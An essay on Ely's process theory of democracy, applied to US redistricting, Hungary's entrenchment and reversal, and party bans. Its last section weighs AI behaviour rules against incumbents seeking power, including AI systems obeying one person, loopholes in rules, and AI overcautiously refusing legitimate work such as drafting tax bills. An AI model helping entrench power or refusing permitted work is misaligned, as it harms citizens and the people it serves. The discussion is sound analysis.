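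Louisiana responded to *Callais* at once by suspending its primary for House seats so that it could redraw the map. Fritze, reporting for CNN, expected the change to leave the state with one fewer Black Democratic member of Congress. Within five weeks of the ruling, Florida, Tennessee, Louisiana and Alabama had all adopted new maps.

Elected officials did not always take the chance to help themselves. In December 2025 Indiana's Republican-controlled senate rejected a new electoral map, despite pressure from the president. The vote is evidence against Ely's argument, because the politicians policed themselves. But several of the Republicans who voted against the map retired or lost their party's nomination soon afterwards, which supports his argument, because a judge with life tenure does not run that risk.

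### What voters did in November 2026

Democrats took the House of Representatives from Republicans despite the new maps. Greene (2026), in *Why Did Republican Redistricting Fail to Stop the Blue Wave?*, called it the biggest Democratic wave in 50 years. Texas Republicans won only one of the five seats they targeted and lost two they already held, according to Hammann and Birenbaum (2026), in *Texas Republicans’ gerrymander backfires as Democrats gain ground in U.S. House delegation*. The man who drew the Texas map told Birenbaum (2026), in *How Texas Republicans’ 2025 congressional gerrymander fell short*, that he had wanted to make the targeted seats "winnable under the right circumstances", which did not arise.

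Analysts disagree about whether redistricting left Republicans worse off. Political Wire's *What the GOP Gerrymandering Backfire Means for 2028* (2026) quotes Aaron Blake of CNN, who counted two Republican wins in 15 targeted districts, with one more going to a runoff. He concluded that the effort had cost the party seats because its North Carolina map spread Republican voters too thinly. But a party can miss most of its targets and still win more seats than it would have under the old maps. *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* (Rakich, 2026) makes that comparison and finds that redistricting gained Republicans seats, with North Carolina as a possible exception. Before the election, the Harvard statistician Kosuke Imai had told Cameron (2026), in *Why Republican redistricting flopped*, that Republican results would be worse without the new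 maps.

Rakich's comparison is more useful for judging entrenchment, since the question is whether a map makes incumbents harder to remove than they would otherwise have been. The Texas totals support the same conclusion. Democrats won about 53 per cent of the House vote there but only 14 of the 38 seats. Some of that gap may come from where people live, and Republicans had drawn the previous map too, but they still kept 63 per cent of the seats after losing the statewide vote by more than five points.

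In her *Rucho* dissent, Kagan was too confident that detailed data and fast computers had made dummymanders unlikely. But she also wrote that modern maps protect politicians against "all but the most titanic shifts in the political tides", and 2026 was such a shift. The maps had not closed the channel of political change, because voters could still remove House Republicans, though it took an unusually large swing.

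Voters also had a more direct remedy in Missouri, where opponents of a new Republican map collected more than 300,000 signatures to force a referendum. The state's highest court unanimously overruled an official who had tried to keep the referendum off the ballot, and in November 62 per cent of voters rejected the map. Such a referendum can only block a map that legislators have already passed. Voters need an initiative, which lets them propose a law, to change who draws the maps without the legislature's help. Kagan noted in 2019 that fewer than half the states allow initiatives, and that North Carolina and Maryland do not.

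### Is the theory at fault, or the Court?

Ely's defenders can point to the aftermath of the 2020 presidential election, when Trump and his allies asked courts to overturn his defeat and dozens of judges from across the political spectrum refused. Doerfler and Moyn mention this episode only as an example of liberals' faith in judges, but it poses a bigger problem for their argument than they acknowledge. If judges mostly follow their ideological allies, the ones appointed by Republicans should have been more willing to help Trump.

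The difference from *Rucho* is probably that the judges had to answer a factual question. A judge can find that there is no evidence officials miscounted votes, whatever she thinks about the ideal electoral system. Similarly, anyone could use a census to check whether districts met the equal-population rule. The districting decisions of the 1960s are also strong evidence for Ely, because the justices imposed that rule on legislators of both parties who did not want it.

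Neither episode quite proves that judges are better than politicians. In 2020 Republican officials who had to face voters also refused to change the result in several states. The Warren Court's best-known interventions set federal judges against state officials. Doerfler and Moyn suggest that such cases may show more about the difference between national and state government than between judges and politicians.

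The legal scholar Nicholas Stephanopoulos blames the present Supreme Court. In *The Anti-Carolene Court* (2019), he argued that the justices had done the reverse of what Stone's footnote and Ely's theory recommend, by refusing to repair failures in the democratic process and stopping others from doing so. He thought this helped the Republican Party entrench itself. On this view, Ely told judges what they ought to do, and the fact that these judges ignored his advice doesn't count against it. *Callais*, decided seven years later, closely fits Stephanopoulos's description.

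Doerfler and Moyn reply that Ely was also recommending who should have the last word. They argue that any power that lets judges do good in this area also lets them do harm, so the recommendation has to rest on how judges will probably behave. They seem right about this. A bad Court discredits the assumption that life tenure will produce judges who ask Ely's questions, though it does not discredit the questions themselves, which Kagan answered competently in dissent.

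Waldron would object to comparing courts and legislatures by their results. Suppose courts were less willing than legislatures to accept strict voter identification laws. Many liberals would count that in favour of courts, and many conservatives would count it against them. An argument that one institution produces more democratic results therefore assumes an answer to the disputed question of which results are more democratic. Waldron would choose between institutions by their procedures instead, and he thinks legislatures are clearly better on that measure because voters can remove legislators.

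Doerfler and Moyn ask whom such an argument is supposed to persuade. It assumes what its opponents dispute, but it can still move people who share the speaker's idea of democracy. They add that Waldron relies on mutual respect between the two sides, which is missing when each believes the other is trying to rig elections. This explains why people go on arguing about results, but it does not help a referee whose decisions both sides have to accept. Waldron's alternative also has a problem, because it relies on voters being able to remove legislators, and a gerrymander weakens that ability. In Tennessee before 1962, the dispute was about the legislature's accountability itself.

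Independence from elections removes one motive for bending the rules, and the Indiana senators' experience suggests that this has some value, but it does not make a referee neutral. An unelected referee still has convictions, and voters cannot remove him if he applies the rules badly. The same would be true of an AI system. Judges have been most reliable when they had a rule that their opponents could check, such as an equal number of people in each district or a count of the ballots, and least reliable when they had to decide for themselves what a fair election would look like.

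## Does the test catch incumbents who entrench themselves by lawful steps?

A rule that anyone can check, such as equal district populations, gives little protection against a party with enough seats to rewrite it, because that party can change the law and then obey it. Landau (2013), in *Abusive Constitutionalism*, pointed to examples in Hungary, Egypt and Venezuela. Military coups had fallen out of favour, so would-be autocrats were using constitutional amendments or new constitutions to make themselves hard to remove and to pack or disable the courts. They still held elections, and their countries became much less democratic without becoming full dictatorships. Landau and Rosalind Dixon added on the law blog Balkinization (2021) that ordinary statutes, court rulings and changes in political practice can have the same effect.

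### Respectable laws in bad combinations

Scheppele (2018) asked in *Autocratic Legalism* why people notice lawful entrenchment so late. Part of her answer is that most people learned to recognise dictators from twentieth-century examples. They watch for a staged emergency, paramilitaries and mass arrests, so a leader who avoids these looks harmless.

Healthy democracies also differ in many ways besides how much power they give their courts. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, which the U.S. Constitution protects. A leader can therefore defend many doubtful rules by truthfully naming a respectable country that has them.

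Scheppele's clearest example concerns electoral districts. American legislatures gerrymander, but they have to keep districts nearly equal in population, and each state draws its own map. Germany lets a district's population vary by 15 per cent either side of the average. This does little harm there because the seats filled from party lists bring each party's total into line with its national vote. A government that combines American gerrymandering with German variation in district size, but omits both systems' safeguards, "can steal an election".

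The two rules reinforce each other. To win three of five districts with 100 voters each, a party needs 153 well-placed supporters. If the law allows a 15 per cent variation, the party can draw three districts of 90 voters and two of 115. It then needs only 46 supporters in each of the three small districts, or 138 in total.

Court reform can be just as ambiguous. The governments of Turkey and Hungary added judges to their constitutional courts and gave those courts many more cases to hear. Critics could not tell whether this was court-packing or overdue help for busy judges.

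### Hungary after 2010

In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 per cent of the vote and 68 per cent of the seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament. Two-thirds of the members could amend the constitution in one vote, so Fidesz and its small ally, the Christian Democrats, could change any law without anyone else's consent. Five of the things they did are worth testing against Ely's questions, one at a time.

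They first wrote a new constitution, the Fundamental Law of 2011, which only their own side supported. Taken alone, this step passes the test, because replacing a constitution does not in itself stop anyone from speaking, voting or standing for office, and Poland and other post-communist countries had also replaced theirs. But the two-thirds majority is weaker evidence of general agreement than it looks, since it rested on little more than half of the vote.

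The Fundamental Law also lists subjects that parliament can regulate only by "cardinal" laws, which need two-thirds of the members present to pass or amend. Hungary had used two-thirds laws since its transition from communism, and they can protect the rules of politics from a narrow majority. The new list covered elections, the courts and the media, but also basic rules on taxes and pensions. Ely's test gives a mixed result, because the requirement binds every party equally and does not keep anyone in office, but a later majority short of two-thirds may be unable to change the pension system.

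The new electoral law had merits. It cut parliament from 386 seats to 199, of which voters fill 106 in single-member districts and 93 from party lists. The old districts had been badly unequal in size, and OSCE/ODIHR election monitors found that the new ones largely fixed this. But some people the monitors interviewed complained that the boundaries had not been drawn independently. Common Dreams says the new map packed urban voters into large districts and spread rural voters, who favoured Orbán, over more districts.

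Two other changes rewarded the largest party. Hungary dropped the second round of voting, which had let supporters of losing candidates unite behind one challenger. It also began adding a district winner's surplus votes to the winning party's list total. If a candidate wins a district by 25,000 votes to 15,000, the runner-up's list still gets the 15,000 votes, as under the old system, but the winner's list now gets 9,999 as well. Britain has no second round either, so dropping it is defensible. The map fails Ely's test even on its own, because the people who drew it had seats at stake and their opponents had no say.

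The fourth step was a new media authority. Most democracies regulate broadcasting, and long terms of office can protect a regulator from politicians. Parliament elects the five members of Hungary's Media Council by a two-thirds vote for nine-year terms, and Fidesz filled every seat with its own nominees. The council allocates radio frequencies and can fine broadcasters. In September 2020 it refused to renew the licence of Klubrádió, a station critical of the government, citing breaches of reporting rules. The station lost its frequency the following February. An observer could probably have objected to the appointments when they were made, because they gave one party control over a channel of political speech for longer than two parliamentary terms.

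The government also enlarged the Constitutional Court and lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges to 62. Countries set many different retirement ages for judges, and 62 is not absurd. But the most senior judges ran Hungary's courts, so the early retirements opened nearly half of the lower-court presidencies, according to Scheppele. The EU's highest court ruled the lower retirement age unlawful in 2012. Concern about elderly judges cannot explain both that change and the one Fidesz made a year later, when, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026), it lifted the age limit for Constitutional Court judges so that five whom it favoured could stay.

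### Judging the steps together

Judging Hungary's measures one at a time misses part of the problem, because Ely's test also covers whether people can reverse a measure, and each of these measures made the others harder to undo. Judged separately, the district map, the media appointments and the selective treatment of judges fail the test. The rest pass or are doubtful, so an observer who considered each measure alone would leave them to politics.

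Suppose Hungarians had wanted a different tax system. Changing the parts that cardinal laws protected would have taken two-thirds of parliament, and therefore a landslide on a map that Fidesz had drawn. Redrawing the map also took two-thirds. To win a landslide, they would have needed to reach rural voters through broadcasters licensed by a council that Fidesz had appointed. If the council treated them unfairly, they could complain to a court that Fidesz had enlarged and filled. The constitutional scholar Gábor Attila Tóth makes the same point in *Gábor Attila Tóth and Ellen Hinsey in Dialogue*, calling the defects "interconnected elements of an autocratic system".

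The April 2014 election gives a rough measure of the combined effect. Common Dreams reports that Fidesz won 45 per cent of the vote and 91 per cent of the districts. That gave it and its ally 133 seats, exactly the two-thirds needed to keep the power to amend the constitution, even though Fidesz's vote share had fallen eight percentage points since 2010. OSCE observers, in *Although parliamentary elections in Hungary offered voters a diverse choice* (2014), found that voters had a "genuine choice", but that biased media coverage, campaign restrictions and the blurring of party and state gave the government an undue advantage.

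The electoral law was only part of the reason. Left-wing parties and the far-right Jobbik had split the opposition, and Batory (2014), in *With the final votes counted, Fidesz has secured a ‘super-majority’ in Hungary*, partly blames the opposition for its defeat. A Hungarian think tank defended the law by arguing that it favoured whichever party was more popular, and calculated that the governing parties would have won 61 per cent of the seats under the old system (quoted in XpatLoop's *OSCE Hungary Report Inaccurate Fundamental Rights Center Finds*, 2014). If that figure is right, it supports the critics' case, because with 61 per cent Orbán would have governed comfortably but would have needed opposition votes to change the constitution or a cardinal law.

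When measures are judged together, a hostile observer can describe any busy government's reforms as a plot. One way to limit this risk is to count only measures that affect a channel of political change, and to ask what an informed person could have predicted from their texts. *How to Detect Abusive Constitutional Practices* (2024) proposes such a "foreseeable effects test" because, it argues, scholars have paid too much attention to leaders' intentions. Hungary's parliament had passed nearly all of the laws described above by the end of 2011, more than two years before the election, so an observer who read them together could have objected in time.

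Another weakness of separate checks is that a government can learn to pass them. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) models an administration that uses AI to review official acts and mark each one "pass" or "flag". The marks must be consistent to be trusted, but that consistency lets a later government learn which acts pass. In the model, once the system deters blatant violations, making it both easier to audit and more standardised can increase the danger. This result is theoretical, not a finding about real agencies, but politicians already do something similar with foreign precedents. Scheppele notes that Hungary, and later Poland, defended their judicial reforms by claiming to have borrowed them from other EU members.

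### What the April 2026 election showed

On 12 April 2026 Orbán lost to Péter Magyar and his new party, Tisza. Few Hungarians had heard of Magyar three years earlier. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, points out that the result was almost the reverse of the previous election's.

| Election | Winner | Share of votes | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 53% | 68% |
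| 2014 | Fidesz | 45% | 67% |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49% | 67% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 68% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 54% | 71% |

In 2022 the main opposition alliance won 37 per cent of the vote but 28 per cent of the seats. In 2026 Fidesz won 38 per cent of the vote but 26 per cent of the seats. The think tank was right that the formula for allocating seats favours the strongest party, whichever it is. But a bonus for the leading party suited a government that most broadcasters also supported.

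Some scholars had overstated how hard such leaders are to remove. Scheppele wrote in 2018 that crowds who cheer them "will find these illiberals impossible to remove", although elsewhere in the same essay she allowed that some of them would fail. Benaidja (2026) judged that Hungary had passed a threshold beyond which a government is insulated from defeat at the polls, but voters then defeated that government. Yaniv Roznai, a constitutional scholar, responds to people who now mock the warnings by saying that no serious scholar had called Hungary a literal dictatorship. Halmai (2018), for example, had written in *The rise and fall of constitutionalism in Hungary* that the country had not returned to being a single-party state or a police state.

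The channels of political change, then, had been narrowed but were still open. It is hard to say how much they had narrowed, because nobody knows how Hungarians would have voted in 2018 or 2022 with fairer broadcasting. Defeating the government took a single challenger with broad support, turnout of 79 per cent and more votes than any Hungarian party had ever won. Végh (2026) concludes in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* that regimes of this kind are more vulnerable than they appear when their opponents coordinate and the government is losing legitimacy.

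Voters also needed to reverse what the incumbents had done, as well as remove them. If seats had been proportional to votes, Tisza would have had about 107 of the 199. Magyar would have become prime minister, but Fidesz could have blocked any change to the constitution, the courts or the electoral system. It could not do so because the electoral law that Fidesz wrote gave Tisza 141 seats. In an interview on Democracy Paradox's *Kim Lane Scheppele on Hungary’s Narrow Path Back to Democracy* (2026), Scheppele said that restoring democratic institutions is possible only after a win with "such a huge majority". An ordinary majority could not have reversed what Fidesz did, so an observer has to ask whether such a reversal is possible as well as whether voters can remove the people in office.

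### Can Ely's heirs do better?

Ely wrote about a country with independent courts and a constitution that was very hard to amend. Several legal scholars have tried to adapt his theory to countries that have neither.

Stephen Gardbaum calls his version comparative political process theory. Tiojanco (2024), in *John Hart Ely would disown Comparative Political Process Theory*, explains that it keeps Ely's premise that politicians cannot be trusted to repair the political process, and adds to the list of ways the process can fail. Gardbaum wants judges to act when a legislature stops holding the executive to account, when a government captures institutions that should be independent of it, or when special interests capture the political process. The second of these fits Hungary well, and a judge using Gardbaum's list could have objected to the media appointments even though Ely's book says little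 about regulators.

Dixon's *Responsive Judicial Review* (2023) focuses more on how firmly courts should intervene. She asks judges to look for power that is becoming a monopoly, problems that legislators overlooked, and reforms that have majority support but never reach a vote. Judges should intervene most firmly against a threatened monopoly of power. For an oversight or a delay, it is often enough to send the matter back to the legislature with a deadline.

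A more cautious school holds that courts should protect democracy without trying to perfect it. Reasonable people disagree about voting systems and second chambers, so judges have no ideal arrangement to aim for and should tolerate many that they dislike. They should still act early when a lawful-looking change would shut out future competition. In Hungary, a court following this approach would probably have left alone the size of parliament and the bonus for winners, but struck down the district map and the selective retirement of judges. This seems the most useful of the three approaches for recognising entrenchment, because it keeps Ely's distinction between a blocked channel and a disappointing policy. It is also fairly consistent with Waldron's case against judicial review, which assumes a legislature in reasonable working order.

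Tiojanco doubts that Ely would have recognised these theories as his own. In *Democracy and Distrust* Ely wanted judges to enforce only norms that a written constitution states or implies, although he read its open-ended clauses broadly. Many of his heirs start from a general model of democracy and apply it to any constitution. Ely also wanted judges to strike down fewer laws, and a longer list of malfunctions gives them more grounds for doing so. The general model may also be wrong for the country. In the Philippines, for example, people regard wide public participation in policymaking between elections as part of democracy, and a court that looked only at competition for office would neglect that participation.

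The "(or maybe not)" in Tiojanco's title refers to Ely's later career. Ely had attacked *Roe v. Wade*, but in 1992 he wrote to the justices who had reaffirmed it that overruling it would have been "a terrible mistake". Tiojanco infers that Ely might have accepted principles from outside the Constitution's text once decades of rulings and legislation had built on them. He also suspects that Ely would have been more willing to accept them had he known what has happened to constitutions around the world.

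All of these theories work only if judges are free to apply them. Orbán made the Constitutional Court one of his first targets, and Scheppele estimates that he took three years to capture it. Landau doubts the best-known legal defence, a doctrine that lets judges strike down constitutional amendments that violate the constitution's basic principles. Would-be autocrats can easily avoid it, for instance by packing the court first or replacing the whole constitution.

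### May a successor break the rules to repair them?

Suppose Magyar had won 107 seats. He could have obeyed the two-thirds rules and left Fidesz's judges, regulators and district map in place, possibly until they helped Fidesz return. Or he could have changed them by simple majority, breaking the constitution. Two days after the election, Verfassungsblog's *The Case for Constitutional Disobedience* (2026) argued that breaking such rules may be justified, and even legally required, for the sake of the constitution's deeper values. The argument has some force, because the rules came from one party and protect that party's advantages from the voters who rejected it.

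But any new majority can make the same argument. Orbán called his 2010 victory a "revolution at the voting booths" and treated it as permission to remake the state. So a defensible exception would have to be narrow. It might allow a simple majority to replace a partisan district map if an independent body drew the new one, because a partisan map affects whether voters can choose their government at all. It would not cover the two-thirds rule on pensions. That rule frustrates a majority too, but once elections are fair, people who dislike it can try to win the seats they need to change it.

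Magyar has been able to do everything lawfully, and he has moved fast. In June his majority limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting past service. According to OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), this in practice bars Orbán from returning. The Bulwark's *What Does Hungary’s New President Mean for Its Post-Orbán Future?* reports that the government has also closed Orbán's Sovereignty Protection Office and temporarily shut down the state news media.

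In July parliament passed a constitutional amendment by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz boycotting. Its main target was President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected to a term ending in 2029. New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026) reports that the amendment also limits members of parliament to 12 years and makes Constitutional Court judges retire at 70. Sulyok signed it, but made much the same complaint that critics had made about Orbán's laws. Xinhua's *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate* (2026) quotes him as saying that it "violates constitutional principles" but that parliament had adopted it by a lawful procedure.

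Human Rights Watch accepts that the government has a mandate to repair the damage, but objects that the public had only five days to comment. It also notes that the constitution already allowed impeachment, which the government chose not to use. But the Constitutional Court would have conducted the impeachment, and the government also wanted to remove that court's president. He was 70, so the new retirement age removed him, much as Fidesz's had removed senior judges in 2011. Writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, McCarthy (2026) argues in *Democratic Mandate, Sovereign Duty* that a mandate to govern is not a licence to dismantle checks.

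Ely's test separates these measures better than general praise or blame does. Removing the president and the judges makes it easier for Magyar to pass laws, but it makes him harder to vote out only if he fills the vacancies with loyalists. He has said he wants a president whom opposition members can support, but the appointments themselves are better evidence than an incumbent's promise.

The term limits are more worrying because they decide who may stand. Tisza had never sat in parliament before 2026, so a 12-year limit will mostly remove veterans of other parties at the next election. Ancsy (2026) reports in *A Fidesz-frakció a Velencei Bizottság delegációjával találkozott Budapesten* that Fidesz made this complaint to the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, when the Commission's delegation visited Budapest in October. There is a good general reason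 to limit how long anyone governs, but it would also support a limit that counted only future service. When Americans limited their presidents to two terms, they exempted the one in office. Magyar's supporters can reply that 16 consecutive years in power had already done the damage a limit should prevent. Still, retroactive counting adds protection against Hungarians choosing Orbán again, and that reason fails under Ely's test.

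The best answer to the successor's dilemma is to judge a repair by the same questions as the original damage, and to insist on the smallest repair that works. A new government may remove its predecessor's unfair advantage but should not keep it for itself. Verfassungsblog's *Two-Thirds Majority Is Essential but Not Enough* (2026) warned the day after the election that a constitutional majority could reproduce the previous regime's habit of making law alone. Magyar has promised a new constitution and a referendum on it. Scheppele, in ECPS's *Prof. Scheppele’s Three Priorities for Hungary*, adds that the electoral system needs redesigning and that the real test is the next election. Giving up the law that turned 54 per cent of the vote into 71 per cent of the seats would be unusually good evidence of Magyar's intentions, because his own party would lose the most.

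### Is banning an anti-democratic party a blocked channel?

A democracy could try to avoid this by keeping parties like Fidesz off the ballot. Germany's constitution lets its Constitutional Court ban parties that seek to abolish the free democratic order, an approach called militant democracy. The court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956.

Banning a party plainly blocks a channel, because its supporters lose their choice, and the remaining parties usually gain. Defenders of bans answer, much as Dahl did, that a majority has no right to end self-government. If a party really would hold no more elections, banning it closes a channel for some voters so that everyone can keep voting in future elections.

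In practice, it is hard to know when to act on the argument. In 2017 the German court found that the far-right National Democratic Party wanted to overthrow the democratic order, but refused to ban it because it was too weak to succeed. That was sensible, but by the time such a party is strong enough to be dangerous, a ban may deprive millions of people of their representatives.

Governments can also abuse the power to ban parties. *Abusive Judicial Review* (Landau and Dixon, 2020) describes courts that banned opposition parties to narrow electoral competition. In Cambodia, the Supreme Court dissolved the main opposition party in 2017, and the governing party won every seat in parliament the following year.

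Militant democracy would not have stopped Orbán either. Fidesz had governed Hungary from 1998 to 2002 and left office after losing an election, so in 2010 a court would have had little evidence for banning the party. Landau argues more generally that militant democracy is hard to use against leaders who work through constitutional change. A ban can pass Ely's test if judges whom the government does not control find that a party is preparing to end elections and has a realistic chance of doing so. Few parties that entrench themselves by lawful steps will provide evidence of this before they win.

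## What rules have been written for AI systems asked to help incumbents keep power?

People had to draft, administer and enforce each of Orbán's measures, and any of them could have refused. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, call people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders "a crucial check on power". Even a dictator has to keep enough soldiers, officials and workers willing to cooperate.

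One of their examples is the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973. President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed the prosecutor, but Nixon had lost two senior officials and the refusals had shown the public that something was wrong.

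Davidson and colleagues worry that leaders will replace such people with AI systems that obey one person. They are writing about systems more capable than the best human experts, and mainly about coups, which are very different from a biased district map. But the argument also applies to everyday administration, where officials have some discretion over how they carry out an order and can tell the press about a bad one. Davidson and colleagues are especially concerned about bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

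People have not reliably refused to help incumbents keep power. In the American South, local officials kept Black citizens from voting for decades, and few of them seem to have been troubled by it. The argument is that a ruler who needs ten thousand clerks still can't be sure how many will refuse. Ten thousand copies of one AI model will mostly make the same decision, so the model's instructions matter far more than any one clerk's conscience.

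### Rules for an AI civil servant

Developers write many of these instructions in a behaviour specification, a published document on how their models should behave and what they should refuse. Davidson and colleagues want rules against helping with coups in these documents and in the contracts under which governments buy AI. They list candidate rules but admit "significant uncertainty" about which would work best. Several concern weapons, hacking or AI systems with hidden loyalties, and the others bear directly on elected incumbents.

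An AI system should follow the law and the processes of the organisation it works in. If a minister needs a committee's approval to remove a regulator, the AI should not help her remove the regulator without it.

An AI system should also follow only orders that fit the official purpose of the institution that uses it. In government this means working for the public, not for the private or political benefit of a person or party. A health ministry's AI could therefore draft an unpopular hospital reform, but it could not choose which hospitals to spare based on whether they are in marginal seats. Davidson and colleagues add that government AI should not help with anyone's personal political campaign.

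The rule prevents an incumbent from using the state's own staff, human or artificial, as a campaign team, but it does not object to politicians using AI to campaign. Davidson and colleagues would like powerful tools for strategy and persuasion to be public where possible, and shared with representatives of every party where public release is too dangerous. Ely would probably have approved, since his comparison with antitrust law favours keeping rivals in the market over limiting how well anyone competes.

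The official-purpose rule works best in a ministry and worst in a legislature, because writing election law is part of a legislature's official purpose, and in many American states so is drawing districts. An AI that checked only whether the task belonged to the institution would have drawn North Carolina's map. The ban on party benefit should prevent this, at least when legislators say outright, as North Carolina's did, that they want more seats for their party, but more careful legislators would leave that out of the request.

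Another of their rules, by contrast, is too broad. Davidson and colleagues write that government AI "should not consolidate the power of ruling officials". Read literally, that would rule out a popular pension programme such as Social Security. The rule needs to distinguish winning support from obstructing rivals, but they don't make that distinction.

The rules for companies come closer to the representation-reinforcement test. AI should not help executives do anything that would undermine the ability of the board or shareholders to oversee them, though executives may still make bad products or close factories. This is nearly Ely's theory, with shareholders in place of voters, and it would be easy to write the same rule for governments.

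Davidson and colleagues also warn that overly cautious rules are easier to remove, because they get in the way of useful work. If an AI keeps refusing legitimate requests, such as drafting tax bills, a government that wants to remove all the AI's limits has a respectable reason to do so.

### Who decides what an unclear rule means?

Any of these rules will sometimes be ambiguous. Davidson and colleagues consider three ways to settle such cases and find a danger in each.

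An AI that follows what a rule's author meant, as people usually do with a friend's badly worded request, could give that author a great deal of secret power. A behaviour specification's author may have had intentions that no other reader could find in it. For example, a company could publish an impeccable rule about elections and privately mean something else by it.

Or a committee could interpret the rules, somewhat as courts interpret the law, and the AI could predict what the committee would decide. But the committee could then seize power itself. If a supreme court announced that it would govern the country, soldiers and officials would ignore it, but an AI trained to defer completely would obey. In a less dramatic version, suggested by Hungary, the government chooses the court's members and the court stays within its formal role. An AI predicting that court's rulings would have predicted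 that most of Orbán's laws would be upheld.

Davidson and colleagues suggest predicting what the committee would say if its members were in their right minds and acting in good faith. They concede that this is less well defined. It is also hard to apply to disputes like *Rucho*, where the majority and the dissenters may all have been acting in good faith.

The remaining approach is to have the AI rely on the text alone and judge what a reasonable reading would be. Someone may then find a loophole the text's writers never anticipated. The AI could learn to reject unreasonable readings, but Davidson and colleagues expect those judgments to become difficult quickly.

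They don't choose between these methods, but they recommend using a very large amount of effort and computing power to find cases where a rule fails, including absurd ones, and to test both the models and the documents against them. That is sensible, but somebody has to decide which answers count as failures. Nearly everyone would agree about a coup but not about a voter identification law, so using this method for incumbents' requests first requires something like Ely's test.

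### OpenAI's rules for governments

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has written its own rules for government customers. *Principles for National Security Partnerships* says that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, rather than unaccountable regimes or "a small group of private actors". Governments sometimes decide to protect the public in ways that involve force or intrusions on privacy. OpenAI writes that "those decisions belong to them" as long as they answer to their public and act within a democratic rule-of-law framework.

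That is close to Ely's division of labour. The company will not support using AI to circumvent elections, audits, approval requirements or the "lines of responsibility" that keep public authority accountable. It also excludes fabricating evidence and retaliating against people for lawfully exercising their rights, both common ways to deal with an opponent.

OpenAI also does not support systems that automatically make or trigger decisions with direct consequences for an identifiable person's rights, liberty or legal status. This partly restores the human check, because a person has to exercise judgment and answer for the result, and can refuse. The check is weak if an official approves several thousand AI recommendations a day. OpenAI recognises that review can become a formality, because reviewers may defer to the system or lack the time to check it.

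The wording leaves gaps that a careful incumbent could use. Postponing an election without authority circumvents it, but holding it on time under a new law and a new map arguably does not. The ban on retaliation covers only the *lawful* exercise of rights, so a parliament can narrow the protection by first making it a crime to insult ministers. And because OpenAI wrote the principles for national security and law enforcement, they have little direct bearing on a parliamentary drafting office, where most of Hungary's entrenchment began.

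OpenAI expects the principles to become clearer through use, building up "case law" as courts do. But its promise to share these precedents covers only the company, not the public. A government's opponents can read a court's judgment and complain that it treated them differently from somebody else, but they could not do this with an internal record of which government requests OpenAI had accepted.

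### The Model Spec

The company's behaviour specification, the Model Spec, applies much more widely. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a core reason for the specification is the belief that control of AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of a few". The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) sets red lines for every use of the company's models. Among other things, OpenAI will not allow anyone to use them for persecution, mass surveillance, "targeted or scaled exclusion" or "eroding participation in civic processes".

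The last of these protects a channel of political change, whether or not the erosion is legal. A law that strikes opposition voters from the roll erodes participation even if parliament passed it properly. But the phrase is short and doesn't settle whether an identity check erodes participation or protects it. The red lines also appear in the overview, which OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers, rather than in the direct instructions to the model that follow.

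Those instructions are ranked, and no user, customer or message from OpenAI can override a "root" rule. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company put root rules above its own system messages only in September 2025. If two root principles conflict, the model should default to inaction. That is a fairly good default against entrenchment, since incumbents usually need something done to keep power, but it would not have helped in Tennessee, where legislators kept their seats for sixty years through inaction.

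Under one root rule, the model must not help manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. The rule applies equally to every party and cause. The model may write a speech on why a candidate is the best choice, but it should refuse to write a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or posts that exploit young Britons' economic anxieties to turn them against the government.

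OpenAI's rule still fits oddly with Ely's presumption in favour of political speech, since campaigns have always said different things to pensioners and students. As OpenAI's last example shows, the rule restrains a government's critics as well as the government. An incumbent with friendly broadcasters can probably do without targeted messages more easily than a new party can. OpenAI defends the rule as caution while its models become more persuasive. That is a legitimate reason, but the rule protects voters from manipulation and does little to stop entrenchment.

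OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address, and that the company has reorganised the document around five values, including minimising harm and being faithful to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the red lines unchanged and the rest largely similar, with some changes that are relevant here.

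The new text gives more weight to violations of applicable law as a reason for root rules, which moves it towards a test of legality. It also bars the model from getting round a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. It warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". Ely would have agreed with that warning, which keeps the AI out of policy decisions.

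As Mowshowitz describes it, OpenAI generally wants the model to warn people who are making a mistake and then let them make it. The new document's example is an angry email that the sender may regret. This approach suits the email because the sender will bear most of the consequences. When a minister's aide asks for help rigging an electoral map, the people the map would harm are not in the conversation, and the aide is unlikely to regret it.

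His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. This would be a serious fault for entrenchment, because a model learns little from an example in which a president asks for help cancelling an election. It would learn more from an example about a voter ID law that accepts hunting licences but not student cards, with an explanation of which facts would change the answer.

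### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic calls its equivalent of OpenAI's Model Spec a constitution, and published a new one for its model Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of "principles and rules of action" and contrasts it with the constitution's "emphasis on character and virtue". He thinks OpenAI's October revision widened the difference. He partly sympathizes with the character approach, since he thinks OpenAI was wrong to play down an earlier instruction to love humanity.

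If he has described the two documents correctly, they carry different risks when an incumbent asks for help. An incumbent can lead a model that follows rules through a series of permitted steps to a result the people who wrote the rules would have hated. A model with good character might notice where the steps were leading even though no rule covered them. For example, it might notice Scheppele's combination of American gerrymandering with German variation in district size.

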